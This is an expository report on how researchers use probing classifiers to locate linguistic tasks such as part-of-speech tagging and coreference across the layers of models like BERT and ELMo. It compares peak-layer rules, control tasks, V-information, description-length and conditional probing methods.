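# Locating computational tasks across the layers of a neural language model

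## What it means to give a task a place in a network

A neural language model makes predictions about text, such as which word comes next, by passing the text through a stack of processing steps called layers. Researchers often assign linguistic tasks to particular layers, saying, for example, that a model tags parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective) near the bottom of the stack and works out what a pronoun refers to near the top. Nobody programs this ordering into the model; it develops as training adjusts the model's numerical weights to improve its predictions, and researchers can only infer it afterwards, from measurements. They usually train a small classifier on the output of each layer and compare the scores. They must then decide how to choose a single layer from those scores, and different methods can put the same task in different layers of the same model.

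### Layers, representations and residual connections

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors make up layer 0 and contain nothing about the surrounding sentence, so the token "watch" gets the same vector in "a gold watch" and in "watch the road". Every later layer computes a new vector for each token in two steps. The attention step mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Much of the work on locating tasks is on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers and its large version has 24.

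The vector that a layer holds for a token is the token's representation at that layer. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) writes $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the representation of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, with $\ell$ running from 0 to the top layer $L$. In BERT-base each representation has 768 numbers. A token's representation depends heavily on its context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors that one word receives in different sentences, in BERT and two other models of the period, and found that they grow less alike in the upper layers. On average, a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5 percent of the variation among that word's vectors.

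A layer does not start from nothing, however. A residual connection carries its input forward and adds the layer's own output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the result is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + r_\ell\left(h^{(\ell-1)}\right),$$

where $r_\ell$ stands for whatever layer $\ell$ computes. If $r_\ell$ contributes nothing that bears on parts of speech, the part-of-speech information from the layer below can still pass through intact. Finding a property at layer 5 is therefore weak evidence that layer 5 worked it out. Layer 1 may have done so, and the four layers after it may simply have left the result alone.

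### Probes and accuracy curves

The small classifier is called a probe, and this report uses the definition in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Let $f$ be the model under study and $f_\ell(x)$ its representation of an input $x$ at layer $\ell$. A probe is a second classifier, $g$, that maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a property $z$, such as a part of speech. To build one, a researcher runs the trained model over text that linguists have annotated, records the vectors, trains $g$ to predict the annotations from them, and scores $g$ on held-out text. In the simplest case, $g$ is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant for each label, and picks the label with the highest total.

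The model's weights stay frozen throughout this procedure. Otherwise, as Tenney and colleagues point out, training could change the model's representations to suit the probing task, and the score would describe the changed model. Some researchers also restrict the probe's input. In *What do you learn from context?* (2019), Tenney, Xia and colleagues gave the probe only the vectors of the words in question. If such a probe recovers information about the rest of the sentence that it couldn't guess from those words alone, the model must have encoded that information in their vectors.

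Repeating the procedure at every layer produces an accuracy curve. The following one is invented, for a model with four layers above the embeddings:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 70 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 85 |

The 70 percent at layer 0 comes from the words alone, without context. That share can be large. Tenney and colleagues found 89 percent of part-of-speech tags already correct at layer 0 of BERT, since most words nearly always belong to the same category. Above layer 0, the task could be placed at layer 3, where the probe scores highest, or at layer 1, where the score rises most from the layer before. The gain is 12 points at layer 1 and only 2 at layer 3.

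Real curves raise the same problem. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, trained probes to decide whether one word in a sentence depends grammatically on another. On a four-layer language model, the probes scored 62, 74, 78, 80 and 73 percent at layers 0 to 4. The peak is again at layer 3 and the largest gain again at layer 1. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, say this shape is common, with a steep start, a flat middle and a drop at the end. They also object to the habit of using the peak to locate a feature. Someone who thinks of a model as a pipeline, in which each module uses the output of earlier ones, mainly wants to know where a feature first emerges, not how long later layers pass it on.

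### The linguistic tasks

Most of the research uses six tasks from traditional language processing. The examples come from two sentences that Tenney, Xia and colleagues use, "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand" and "Mary pushed John".

| Task | What the system has to determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | The grammatical category of a single word | "brand" is a noun |
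| Constituents | The category of a group of words that forms a unit in the sentence | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
| Dependency parsing | Which word each word attaches to, and in what grammatical relation | "Mary" is the subject of "pushed" |
| Named entities | What kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney" is an organization |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | Mary is the pusher, John the one pushed |
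| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Disney" and "it" do |

A probe often solves an easier version of the task than the name suggests. Tenney and colleagues give the probe the relevant words and ask only for the label. For dependencies, the probe receives a word and the word it attaches to, and names the relation between them. Blevins and colleagues ask whether a given pair of words is connected at all, and Kunz and Kuhlmann ask how many positions away the attachment lies. These three versions of the dependency task may not peak at the same layer, so a claim about where a model "does parsing" is definite only if it specifies which version was tested.

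### Early work, 2015 to 2018

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. The practice of putting a linear probe at every layer comes largely from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points of a network without disturbing it. They trained each probe to predict the same image categories as the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, the probes' error fell from 94 percent after the first block of layers they measured to 31 percent after the last, with one tiny reversal on the way. This curve raises little question about location, because training pushes the last layer to make exactly these categories easy to separate. Linguistic probes are different because a language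 model is trained to predict words, and nothing in that objective requires part-of-speech information to be easiest to read at the top.

The evidence from 2018 came mainly from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one token at a time while carrying a running state, and that can be stacked in layers. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which has two such layers. The lower layer worked better for syntactic tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, and the upper layer worked better for telling apart the meanings of an ambiguous word.

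Blevins and colleagues tested for an ordering in finer detail. For each word, they had a probe predict its part of speech, then the label of the smallest constituent around it (its "parent" in the syntax tree), then the labels of the next two larger constituents (its grandparent and great-grandparent). They did this for recurrent networks trained in four different ways. In the network trained to label semantic roles, part of speech peaked at layer 1, the parent label at layer 2, and the two larger constituents at layer 3. They report that depth in the network matches depth in the tree for all four kinds of training, but in their figures for the language model, all four properties peak at layer 2. The largest gain over the previous layer, however, comes at layer 1 for part of speech and parent, and at layer 2 for grandparent and great-grandparent. Whether this model shows an ordering therefore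 depends on whether one compares peaks or gains.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, tested whether the ordering depends on the type of network. They compared a four-layer recurrent model, a six-layer transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through sliding filters. Part-of-speech accuracy peaked at layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively, constituents at or above those layers, and coreference near the top of each model. This agreement across three different designs is good evidence that the pattern is not specific to one architecture. However, they measured coreference without training a probe. In 904 sentences that contained both a pronoun and its antecedent, they picked the earlier noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's. This found the right noun 52 to 57 percent of the time at the best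 layers, compared with 47 percent for the best simple rule. The difference in depth between the coreference and part-of-speech peaks may therefore reflect the different methods as well as the different tasks.

In 2019, Tenney and colleagues extended the ordering to BERT, from part-of-speech tags in the lower layers to coreference in the higher ones. Their result is the best-known version of the pipeline picture.

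### Why researchers want a location

One reason to map tasks onto layers is to explain the network in familiar terms. Older language systems used features that a person could name, such as word classes and syntactic categories. Belinkov and Glass (2018) observe in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that much of the work on neural models tries to find out how networks represent these same concepts without being given them.

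Locating tasks also helps anyone who must choose which layer's representations to feed into another system, since the top layer is often not the best choice. When Peters and colleagues let each downstream system learn its own weighted mix of ELMo's layers, question answering improved from 84.7 to 85.2 and semantic role labelling from 84.1 to 84.8, compared with using the top layer alone. These gains were small but took almost no extra work. Findings about layers have occasionally influenced system design too. Belinkov cites a question-answering model from 2020 whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately, on the grounds that lower layers deal mostly with local information. He adds that such successes were few when he wrote.

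Other researchers locate a task because they want to change what the model does and need to know where to intervene. This use has grown with large language models. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting software vulnerabilities, says that probes are still typically placed after each layer. It also mentions work that used probes to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

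The relevant layer depends on the purpose. Explaining how a model reaches a result requires finding the layer that produced it. Someone choosing features wants the layer where the result is easiest to read, whichever layer produced it. An edit has no effect unless later layers depend on what it alters.

### Present, readable, used

A sentence like "layer 3 encodes part of speech" can make any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

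The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, could recover the property from the representation better than chance. Presence is a poor guide to location. Alain and Bengio make this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, so a layer's vectors taken together never contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the ordered input tokens did. A single token's vector can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. Probe accuracy still rises across the layers, even though the sentence's vectors as a whole gain no information.

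Accuracy rises across the layers as the information becomes easier to read, and how easy it is depends on the reader. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. An accuracy curve measures how easily one kind of probe can read the information, rather than how much information is there. In the invented curve, the fall from 88 to 85 percent at layer 4 may only mean that the layer stores the same information in a form this probe reads less well. For the same reason, a low score does not show that the information is absent, as Tenney and colleagues caution about their own results.

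The strongest claim is that the model uses the information when it produces its output. Probe scores alone cannot establish this, because the probe learns from recorded vectors and its score does not depend on the model's own predictions. Belinkov and Glass describe a study of machine translation in which a classifier could recover the tense of a sentence from the model's internal vectors about 90 percent of the time, while the translations had the correct tense only 79 percent of the time, so some of the recoverable information evidently did not reach the output. Belinkov also reports a later experiment in which he and two colleagues built training sets where a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, in which a researcher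 alters the representation and records what happens to the output.

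## Choosing the probe and deciding what counts as information

Probe scores often rise from one layer to the next, even though the data processing inequality rules out any gain in information about the sentence as a whole. Researchers disagree about what the scores measure instead, and the choice of probe depends on the answer.

### Why a perfect probe could not locate anything

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply the definition of information behind this inequality to probing. Let $T$ be a word's part of speech and $R$ its representation. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits it takes to tell someone the tag if they know nothing about the word. $H(T \mid R)$ is the number of bits it still takes if they have the vector and make perfect use of it. The difference is the mutual information:

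$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because that requires the true probability of each tag given each vector. A trained probe $q$ provides a substitute, its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. An imperfect probe never needs fewer bits than a perfect one, so

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

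A better probe gives an estimate closer to the true amount of information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-scoring probe they can train, however complex it is. Keeping probes simple, as is usually advised, only makes the estimate worse.

They then compare BERT with its input. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two tokens in different contexts, which is plausible for vectors of several hundred real numbers. In principle, one could then work backwards from the vectors to the sentence $S$, and

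$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \geq I\big(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

The first step applies the inequality to running BERT, and the second applies it to inverting BERT. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and BERT neither adds nor removes linguistic information. The proof is not specific to BERT's top layer, so a perfect probe with access to all the vectors would get the same score at every layer where the assumption holds. That score would measure only how far English sentences determine their tags, rather than any property of the model.

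The same paper's experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. In eleven languages, the researchers probed multilingual BERT and, for comparison, fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks of different sizes and kept the best. In English, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which BERT's vectors left 0.23 unexplained and fastText's left 0.39. In Turkish the order was reversed, with 0.36 bits unexplained for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. A perfect probe would do at least as well with BERT as with fastText, because it could identify the word from BERT's vector and then look up the fastText vector. The actual probe, trained on about 38,000 Turkish words, could not do this. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to this difficulty and call for a rigorous definition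 of how easy information is to extract, which they do not attempt.

### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They replace the perfect reader with a limited one. The researcher first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each label $y$. The uncertainty that remains is that of the best predictor in the family:

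$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity when the predictor receives no input. The $\mathcal{V}$-information from $X$ to $Y$ is the reduction in uncertainty that the input brings:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The family $\mathcal{V}$ must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that $\mathcal{V}$-information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information becomes mutual information and the data processing inequality applies again. With a smaller family, the inequality can fail. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but ordinary readers can learn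 the plans only after decryption.

A small example shows how a layer can make information usable by a linear probe. Suppose a layer holds two numbers for each word, $a$ and $b$, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The label is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Together they determine the label, so the mutual information between the layer and the label is 1 bit. However, no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the two labels. A linear probe can do no better than give each label a probability of 50 percent every time, so the $\mathcal{V}$-information is 0. Now let the next layer keep both numbers and add their product, $ab$. The sum $a + b - 2ab$ equals 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so a linear probe can get every label right. The $\mathcal{V}$-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

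$\mathcal{V}$-information defines "accessible information" precisely. It can rise or fall from layer to layer even when mutual information is constant, so it is more useful for locating a task. But a layer can be the best one only for a particular family of probes, such as linear probes or networks of a certain size. Xu and colleagues show that researchers can estimate $\mathcal{V}$-information from a limited sample with a known margin of error, which grows with the complexity of the family. The framework is still in use, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses it because it puts many different comparisons on one scale, in bits.

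### How powerful the probe should be

The usual choices are linear probes and small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, which can combine features nonlinearly. Supporters of linear probes want to find information that is easy to access. Supporters of larger probes point out that a linear probe would miss a useful property that the model encodes nonlinearly, as it may do.

A larger probe is also better at memorizing. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it recognizes the word "walk", without any information about the word's role in the sentence. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45 and kept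 it the same everywhere. "Walk" might always count as a preposition and "the" always as a plural noun. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo above the embeddings, they found:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
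|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, and it memorizes so well that even this small advantage may have nothing to do with grammar. Reducing it to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy. Dropout, a common regularization method that randomly switches off units during training, did not improve selectivity, which was 4.1 with dropout. The case for linear probes is weaker when the task is to find which word each word attaches to, where the network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent and the simpler probe 89.0. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe may miss some information about syntax.

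Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, even though remembering words is part of knowing a language. They also consider the control task unnatural, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control version. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and it reached 74 percent on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe, not from the representation.

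This assumption matters when researchers compare layers, because a probe needs to identify the word to solve the control task, and word identity is easier to read from some layers than from others. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1, which would help the probe with both real and random tags. On that reading, the higher selectivity at layer 2 may only mean that the word itself is harder to recognize there, not that its part of speech is easier to read.

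Researchers still use control tasks, usually adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a representation taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task when researchers insert it elsewhere. Representations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among representations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive, because the probe may or may not have relied on a shortcut. This is safer than taking it as evidence that the property is absent.

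### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The more regular the relation between vectors and labels, the shorter her message can be.

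In the online version, she sends the labels in blocks. The first block has no model behind it and costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. If block $i$ ends at example $t_i$ and there are $S$ blocks, the total is

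$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four kinds. The first 100 cost 2 bits each, or 200 bits. With one layer's vectors, the next 300 labels cost 0.5 bits each and the last 600 cost 0.2, for a total of 470 bits. With another layer's vectors the probe learns more slowly, so the middle block costs 1.5 bits per label and the total is 770. Both probes do equally well on the last block, but the first layer's vectors let the probe learn the task from fewer examples.

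The variational version instead has Alice send the probe's weights along with the labels. A probe that needs many precise weights makes the message longer, so the method penalizes complexity and researchers don't have to choose a probe size by hand. The online version is easier to run because it trains an ordinary probe repeatedly on growing portions of the data.

Voita and Titov tested both versions on ELMo, using a large probe with two hidden layers. The table shows their results for part-of-speech tagging. Selectivity is the difference between their two accuracy figures, and the last column is the length of the online code for the real tags.

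| Layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 |

Layer 1 ranks best by accuracy and description length, while layer 2 ranks best by selectivity. The accuracy ranking changes with the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48 percent and layer 2 scored 97.31, but with another they scored 97.38 and 97.48. The ranking by description length was the same for all five seeds. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the description length for the random tags was much longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173.

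Description length does not always identify a single best layer. Voita and Titov say that their two codes agree, and the overall trends do, but in two of the seven tasks they tested with a version of ELMo trained on less text, the codes are shortest at different layers. For named entities, the variational code is shorter at layer 1 (27 kilobits, against 30 at layer 2), while the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 (26 kilobits, against 27 at layer 1). The codes also disagree about the best layer for classifying the relation between two words. These margins are small, so it is safer to report both cases as ties.

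### Which vector the probe receives

A layer holds one vector per token, and many words consist of several tokens. Pimentel and colleagues average the vectors of a word's tokens, while others use the vector of just one. The choice matters more in decoder models, which include most current large language models, because a token's vector there cannot reflect later tokens. For example, the vector for the first token of "unhappiness" cannot reflect the rest of the word. In encoder models such as BERT, every token's vector can reflect the whole sentence.

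The researcher must also decide what text to put around the word. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested whether this changes where a property seems to be. They took 58 properties of words from psychological research, such as how often a word occurs, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. They probed five encoders and five decoders with up to 32 billion parameters, and obtained each word's vector in three ways:

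- They gave the model the word alone.
- They put it in the template "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- They averaged its vectors over 50 sentences from a web corpus.

The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the human scores from the vectors of 4,000 words. They measured $R^2$, the share of variation in the scores that the probe explains, and subtracted the $R^2$ for shuffled scores to get selectivity. The two methods with context raised median selectivity by 0.112 over isolated words, with gains for all 58 properties. They also gave flatter curves, which stayed at 80 to 90 percent of the maximum through much of the network, whereas the curves for isolated words had sharper and later peaks. Tikhomirova and Wulff find that changing the extraction method matters about as much as changing the model.

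The order of the properties was more stable than their exact positions. With the averaged vectors, word frequency peaked in earlier layers than properties such as concreteness and pleasantness. Every pair of models agreed on the order to some extent, with rank correlations above 0.30. This supports claims that one property becomes accessible earlier than another, but not that pleasantness is "at layer 20".

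Their results also show how much the choice of measure can matter. In the encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 30 percent of the best layers by raw $R^2$, but only 7 percent by selectivity. One possible reason is that $R^2$ on shuffled scores was always negative, as low as −0.58, so subtracting it raised selectivity. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity simply because the probe does worse on the shuffled scores there.

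### Which point inside the layer

A transformer layer is a sequence of operations, and a researcher can take vectors from any of them. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues compared eight points within each layer in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). These include the outputs of the attention step, the parts of the feed-forward network, and the two normalization steps, which rescale the vector before attention and before the feed-forward network. They tested nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. Their language experiments used more than 54,000 probes, each of which took the average of a text's token vectors as input.

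In eight of the nine models, probes scored highest on the second normalization step, just before the feed-forward network. The layer's final output, which most researchers use, was not the best point in any of them. For Qwen3 8B, probes scored 57.6 percent on the output of the last layer. In a layer 60 percent of the way up, they scored 58.3 percent on the output and 61.1 percent on the second normalization step. Across the models, always probing that step at that depth captured 86 percent of the improvement available from searching every layer and every point. Searching every layer but always using its final output captured 39 percent.

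The second normalization step only rescales a vector the model has already computed, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information. If rescaling makes that vector easier for a linear probe to read, it increases $\mathcal{V}$-information in the same way as the product $ab$ did. These tasks concern whole texts, so the results may not carry over to tagging single words. But the results show that "layer 20" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies a point within the layer.

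### Predicting the vector from the features

All of these probes predict a property from a vector. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoding probe, which instead predicts the vector from a set of known properties. This addresses a weakness of ordinary probing. If one probe reaches 90 percent on part of speech and another reaches 70 percent on speaker identity, the scores do not show which property shapes the representation more.

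The researchers fit a linear model to predict each layer's vectors from all the properties together, and record the share of variation it fails to explain. They then remove one group of properties and fit the model again. In an invented example, the unexplained share rises from 0.50 to 0.53 without syntax and to 0.62 without word meaning. Word meaning then contributes more, but syntax still contributes something that word meaning cannot replace. In BERT-base, removing the lexical features (fastText vectors) raised the unexplained share more than removing the syntactic ones at every layer. Removing syntax also raised it at every layer, so the syntactic information in BERT is not just a side effect of its lexical information.

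Predicting a property from a layer's vectors and predicting the vectors from the property can give quite different results. Shen and colleagues trained a speech model to identify speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still recognize speech sounds well above the baseline, but features describing those sounds explained almost none of the variation in the vectors. This can happen because a probe can put large weights on a direction in which the vectors hardly vary, so a property may be easy to read from a layer even if it explains little of the variation there.

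Encoding probes also make it hard to compare different kinds of information, because the number of dimensions used to describe each kind can affect its measured contribution. In a test on a speech model, cutting the lexical features from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their measured contribution to 57 percent of its original value. Lexical features may therefore lead syntactic ones partly because of how the researchers described each kind of information. Comparing the same features across models is safer. Like ordinary probes, encoding probes detect only statistical associations.

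### What to report with a layer number

A layer number can be interpreted only if the report also states the settings behind it. The examples below are invented.

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and layer numbering | BERT-base, layers 0 to 12, with layer 0 the embeddings |
| Task and data | Name the relation between two given words; 12,000 annotated sentences |
| Text around the word | The original sentence |
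| Vector | Mean over the word's pieces, at the layer's final output |
| Probe and training | Linear, weight decay 0.01, five random seeds |
| Score and control | Cross-entropy in bits, with the same score on random labels |
| Rule for choosing the layer | Lowest cross-entropy, listing all layers within the variation between seeds |

The layer numbering convention belongs in the report because papers differ. Odonnat and colleagues number the first transformer layer 0, so their layer 21 would be layer 22 in a report that reserves 0 for the embeddings. The number of training examples also belongs in the report, because a small training set favours layers from which a probe can learn with few examples. When the curve of probe performance across layers is flat, a range such as "layers 8 to 15" describes the result better than a single peak, which might shift with another random seed.

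## Finding the layer where a task is most accessible

Once a researcher has fixed the model, the data and the probe, the usual rule is to place a task at its peak layer, where the probe scores highest. The researcher trains a separate probe on each layer, including layer 0, with the same kind of probe, the same training examples and the same amount of tuning. The next step is to subtract the layer-0 score from each of the other scores and take the layer with the largest difference. The subtraction compares each layer with the global baseline, which is what a probe can learn from the word embeddings alone:

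$$G_i = \text{Acc}(\text{layer } i) - \text{Acc}(\text{layer } 0).$$

In the invented curve used earlier, layer 0 scored 70 percent and layers 1 to 4 scored 12, 16, 18 and 15 points higher, so the peak is at layer 3. Subtracting layer 0's score doesn't move the peak, because it lowers every score by the same amount. It only changes how much of each score is attributed to the layers above layer 0. For example, a probe on BERT's layer 0 already gets 89 percent of part-of-speech tags right, so a score of 97 percent at a higher layer is an improvement of 8 points.

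The meaning of the baseline depends on which vector the probe receives. Many sentence-level experiments with BERT use the vector of a special token at the start of every input. At layer 0 this vector is identical for all sentences, so the probe can only guess the most common label. If the probe instead receives the average of the word vectors, layer 0 carries information about which words the sentence contains, so the baseline is much stronger.

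The highest of twelve layer scores is likely to be slightly too high, because part of that layer's lead may be due to chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one held-out set and reporting its score on another.

### Ten sentence tasks on BERT-base

The best-known map of peak layers in BERT-base, from 2019, uses ten probing tasks from SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors. Two of the tasks test surface features of the sentence, three test its syntax and five test its meaning.

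| Level | What the probe has to determine | Peak layer | Accuracy there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | How long the sentence is, in ranges | 3 | 96.2 |
| Surface | Which word from a fixed list it contains | 4 | 69.8 |
| Syntax | How deep its syntax tree is | 6 | 41.3 |
| Syntax | Which constituents make up its top level | 7 | 84.1 |
| Syntax | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 9 | 87.0 |
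| Meaning | The tense of the main verb | 9 | 90.0 |
| Meaning | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 6 | 88.1 |
| Meaning | Whether the object is singular or plural | 7 | 82.2 |
| Meaning | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 12 | 65.2 |
| Meaning | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 9 | 78.7 |

These results led to the slogan that BERT's lower layers capture the surface of a sentence, its middle layers the syntax and its upper layers the meaning. The peaks support the first part, since both surface tasks peak below all the others. Accuracy for sentence length also falls from 96.2 percent at layer 3 to 69.5 percent at layer 12. The split between syntax and meaning is much less clear. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic tasks. Only the replaced-word task peaks higher. Without it, the two groups have almost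 the same average peak, 7.3 for syntax and 7.75 for meaning.

Even these peaks are less definite than they look in the table, because many of the curves are nearly flat. For tense, the scores at layers 6 to 11 differ by at most 0.3 points. SentEval's test sets contain 10,000 sentences, so an accuracy of 90 percent has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the curve gives little reason to prefer layer 9 to layer 6 or layer 11. The curve for swapped clauses is more informative, since it rises from 54 percent at layer 1, close to chance, to 79 percent at layer 9.

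The experiments used a copy of BERT with random weights as the baseline, rather than layer 0. This copy has learned nothing, but its vectors still depend on the input, so a probe can often read simple properties from them. From layer 6 upwards, the probe read sentence length better from the random copy than from the trained model, and at layer 12 the difference was 21 points. Training therefore made sentence length harder to read in the upper layers, and the low scores there are not just a result of passing the input through many layers.

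The peak also depends on how hard the test examples are. In tests of subject-verb agreement, BERT needed deeper layers when the subject and verb were far apart. Agreement could therefore peak at a deeper layer on a test set with many long sentences than on one with short sentences, even with the same model and probe.

### Conditional probing against layer 0

Subtracting the layer-0 score from a later layer's score measures how well that layer replaces the embeddings. A probe at layer 8, for example, receives only that layer's activations, so it has to get both the word's identity and its context from them. If identity has become hard to read, the probe may do worse even though the layer holds more useful information about context.

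In 2021, Hewitt and colleagues introduced conditional probing to separate the two. They give the probe the layer together with the baseline and measure the improvement over the baseline alone:

$$C_i = \text{Acc}(\text{layer } i \text{ with layer } 0) - \text{Acc}(\text{layer } 0).$$

In practice, the two vectors go end to end, so a probe on BERT-base receives 1,536 numbers instead of 768. The baseline probe can receive layer 0 followed by 768 zeros, which keeps the two probes the same size. The method extends $\mathcal{V}$-information, the measure of what a limited family of probes can extract. In bits, the amount that layer $i$ adds to layer 0 is

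$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \text{layer } 0) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \text{layer } 0, \text{layer } i).$$

In an invented example of how the peak can move, 80 of 100 words have only one possible part of speech and the other 20, like "watch", are ambiguous. Layer 0 encodes each word's identity but no context, so its probe gets the 80 right and half of the 20. Layer 4 contains more context than layer 2, but word identity is harder to read from it.

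| | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous words right, of 80 | 80 | 79 | 76 |
| Ambiguous words right, of 20 | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| Accuracy alone (%) | 90 | 95 | 94 |
| Gain over the global baseline | – | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy with layer 0 (%) | – | 96 | 98 |
| Conditional gain | – | 6 | 8 |

The task is most accessible at layer 2 with the global baseline and at layer 4 with conditional probing. The conditional result is later because layer 0 already supplies the tags of unambiguous words, so the layer being probed only has to help with the rest. Even a linear probe can combine the two layers. For an unambiguous word, layer 0's contribution to the score can be large enough to determine the tag. For an ambiguous word, layer 0 gives two tags similar scores, and layer 4's contribution decides between them.

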